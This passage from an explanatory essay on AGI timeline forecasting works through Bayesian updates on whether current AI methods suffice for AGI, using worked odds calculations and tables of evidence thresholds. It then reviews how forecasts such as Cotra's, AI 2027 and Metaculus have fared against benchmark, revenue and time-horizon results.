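1.5 × 0.55 ÷ 0.90 = 0.92

Odds of 0.92 correspond to a probability of 0.92 ÷ 1.92, so *p* falls to 48 percent. The drop is only 12 points because she never thought AGI was likely that soon. Someone who started with the same *p* but gave AGI a 90 percent chance of arriving within five years if current methods suffice would have to lower *p* to 14 percent.

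After the five years, her chance of AGI in the next five is 43 percent, up from 31 percent at the start, even though *p* is lower. This is partly because the search for a replacement has had time to make progress. Her median date still moves from year 8 to about year 12, although she hasn't changed any of her assumptions. A forecast date can therefore move later without the forecaster having made a mistake.

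She should count only the years in which developers were trying. If governments stopped development for two of the five years, developers had three years to work. Current methods had a 27 percent chance of succeeding in that time, if she spreads the 45 percent evenly. A replacement had no chance, because she assumes that developing one takes four years. *p* then falls only to 52 percent.

### A surprising success

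Suppose researchers plan to repeat the trial in which AI agents wrote two conference papers and reviewers rejected both. This time, newer models get twenty unpublished research questions. They pass if reviewers who don't know which papers came from AI accept them as often as papers by people. The forecaster gives a pass a 50 percent chance if current methods suffice for AGI and 15 percent if they don't. If the models pass:

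1.5 × 0.50 ÷ 0.15 = 5

That raises *p* to 83 percent. If they fail, the odds become 1.5 × 0.50 ÷ 0.85, or 0.88, and *p* falls to 47 percent.

Before the trial, she thinks a pass has a 36 percent chance. Her *p* would be 83 percent after a pass and 47 percent after a failure. Weighted by the chance of each result, these average 0.36 × 83 + 0.64 × 47, or 60 percent, which is her present *p*. Under Bayes' rule this average always equals the present *p*, so anyone who would raise *p* after a success has to lower it after a failure. An optimist who treats every failed test as "not yet", without lowering *p*, is breaking the rule.

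| Evidence | Chance if current methods suffice | Chance if they don't | *p* moves from 60% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years without AGI | 55% | 90% | 48% |
| AI papers pass blind review | 50% | 15% | 83% |
| AI papers fail blind review | 50% | 85% | 47% |
| Another year of benchmark gains | 95% | 85% | 63% |

### RAND's test of sufficiency

Higher benchmark scores can't settle the dispute because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, both sides expect scores to keep rising (last row of the table). They propose testing models whose training runs cost $10 billion or more on reasoning unlike anything in the training data, questions of cause and effect, and long problems with many steps. In early 2026, training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion. Strong results would support the view that current methods suffice. If performance levelled off or stayed unreliable despite far more computing power,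 that would strengthen the case for a new architecture.

A much larger training run would be a good test in principle because the two sides predict different results, but outsiders may not know when one is taking place. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that no leading company had yet completed a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The estimate was very uncertain because companies disclose so little. A company that spends ten times as much will also change its data and training methods, so outsiders won't be able to attribute an improvement to scale alone.

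Nobody can reliably distinguish real generalisation from skilful recombination of training examples, and tests quickly become outdated. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath among the tests on which models were well below expert level. By September, a model had solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier. A fair test would use private tasks written after the model's training ended.

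Sarma and colleagues also name two developments that should make people reconsider long timelines: AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first could easily mislead a forecaster. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a time horizon of years to decades at 50 percent reliability on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90 percent reliability, it predicts a horizon of only hours or days. A forecaster who expects this whether or not current methods suffice for AGI shouldn't raise *p* much when it happens. AI completing a month-long project whose success no program can check would be much stronger evidence.

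Sarma and colleagues note that more automation of research might only keep progress at its present pace. Most of the data also comes from companies that gain from emphasising AI's role. Automation may also bring a replacement for current methods sooner, which raises F₂ but not necessarily *p*.

### Results to name in advance

A forecaster who waits to see a result can interpret almost any outcome as support for her view. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* shows how to avoid this. It defines Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" in testable terms, describes the progress that would have to come first, and puts the chance that the prediction comes true at about 6 percent.

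The thresholds below are illustrative, but each refers to something that researchers could measure.

| Evidence | Would raise *p* | Would lower *p* | Would change little |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of task at the next training scale | The larger model solves most of a private set of tasks that defeated the smaller one | It fails about as often as the smaller one | Higher scores on public benchmarks |
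| Data efficiency | A model learns an unfamiliar job from at most ten times as many examples as a new employee needs | It still needs over a hundred times as many after two more generations of models | Cheaper training on the same amount of data |
| Learning during use | Over three months in one job, an agent keeps pulling ahead of a copy whose memory researchers erase every night | Its advantage stops growing after the first week, even in newer models | A longer context |
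| Research without human help | AI takes most projects from the choice of question to the conclusion, and outside reviewers rate the work as highly as people's | People still have to choose the directions after two more generations of models | AI writes a larger share of the code |

She also has to decide beforehand which changes count as ordinary improvements. Suppose a company overcomes forgetting by updating a model's weights every night. A defender of LLMs would call this an improvement, but a critic might call it the new paradigm he had asked for. One workable rule is to count a change towards *p* if developers can apply it to an existing pretrained transformer. Nightly updates would count under this rule, but LeCun's design would not.

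Several good results may also reflect the same advance. If two independent tests were each as informative as the blind review, passing both would raise *p* to 94 percent. But if passing one made passing the other almost certain, whether or not current methods suffice, the second pass should leave *p* close to 83 percent.

### How recent forecasts have fared

The forecasts of the past six years contain several large errors, and most of them concern something other than whether current methods work.

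Most of the error in Cotra's 2020 forecast came from underestimating algorithmic progress, according to figures in Astral Codex Ten. She and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation. The computing power in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year, compared with the roughly 2.8-fold their assumptions implied, and algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year, compared with about 1.3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the combined gap. Much of the rest comes from longer training runs, which neither forecaster included.

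In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her forecast earlier, to a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. One reason was that progress had been faster than she expected. Another was that she now thought training on short tasks might be enough, and this change of view about methods is a reason to raise *p*. She had also adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI, which makes the date earlier even without new evidence about AI and means that her old and new probabilities refer to slightly different events.

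*AI 2027* offers more to check because its authors filled it with dated predictions. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. The errors were of several kinds:

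- **Capability:** The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, was supposed to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5 percent.
- **Money:** OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late.
- **Measurement:** AI's contribution to research was behind schedule mainly because the authors had overestimated it at the start.

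By August, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 percent, and Kokotajlo used 75 percent. Progress may not have sped up by that much, because the group had stopped counting the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the large miss on SWE-bench. The scenario had also expected China to consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026, which the group thinks hasn't happened. This error was about politics, so it has no bearing on *p*.

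In its February review, the group named some of the measures it would watch. If progress matched the scenario's pace, the 80 percent time horizon would be about three working weeks by the end of 2026, and AI would be speeding up AI software research 1.9-fold. By November, METR's 50 percent horizon was about one working week. If the 80 percent horizon is still 5.5 times shorter, as it was for GPT-5, it is about 7 hours, four doublings short of the prediction. Yet the estimated speedup at Anthropic was 1.7-fold, nearly on schedule. A forecaster who followed only one of these measures would therefore judge the scenario's accuracy very differently depending on which one it was.

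Other forecasters also erred in both directions. Respondents to a survey about 2025 overestimated the year-end SWE-bench score, expecting 88 percent when the actual score was 81 percent, but they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel that repeatedly answers such questions. The institute has concluded from recent results that its median expert substantially underestimates progress on benchmarks.

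Accuracy about benchmarks may not show who is right about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people can expect the same scores as everyone else but have long timelines because they trust benchmarks less. Errors are easier to see when a forecast has a clear target. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year was "mostly false", but AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge. A forecast that a particular series of OpenAI models would probably solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 was clearly false.

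Some AGI forecasts moved later in 2025. Kokotajlo's went from about 2027 to about 2030, then moved earlier again in 2026. Most of that delay came from his group rebuilding its model, and much less came from disappointing results. Metaculus forecasts also moved later in 2025 and 2026. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait had shrunk from about 50 years to five in the years before that. Some delay is expected simply because time passes without AGI. In the mixture example, one such year moves the median about half a year later.

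None of these errors happened because deep learning stopped improving, which is some evidence against a high risk of a stall. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 thought the yearly chance of a stall was equally likely to be 5 or 20 percent. Six years without a stall had a 74 percent chance at the lower rate and a 26 percent chance at the higher one, so she should now favour the lower rate by nearly three to one. Even after this update, she should put the chance of a stall within the next five years at 34 percent, down from 45 percent in 2020. Forecasters' records from those six years don't show how well they handle a change of paradigm, and Sarma and colleagues warn that accuracy on short, precise questions may not carry over to long, vague ones.
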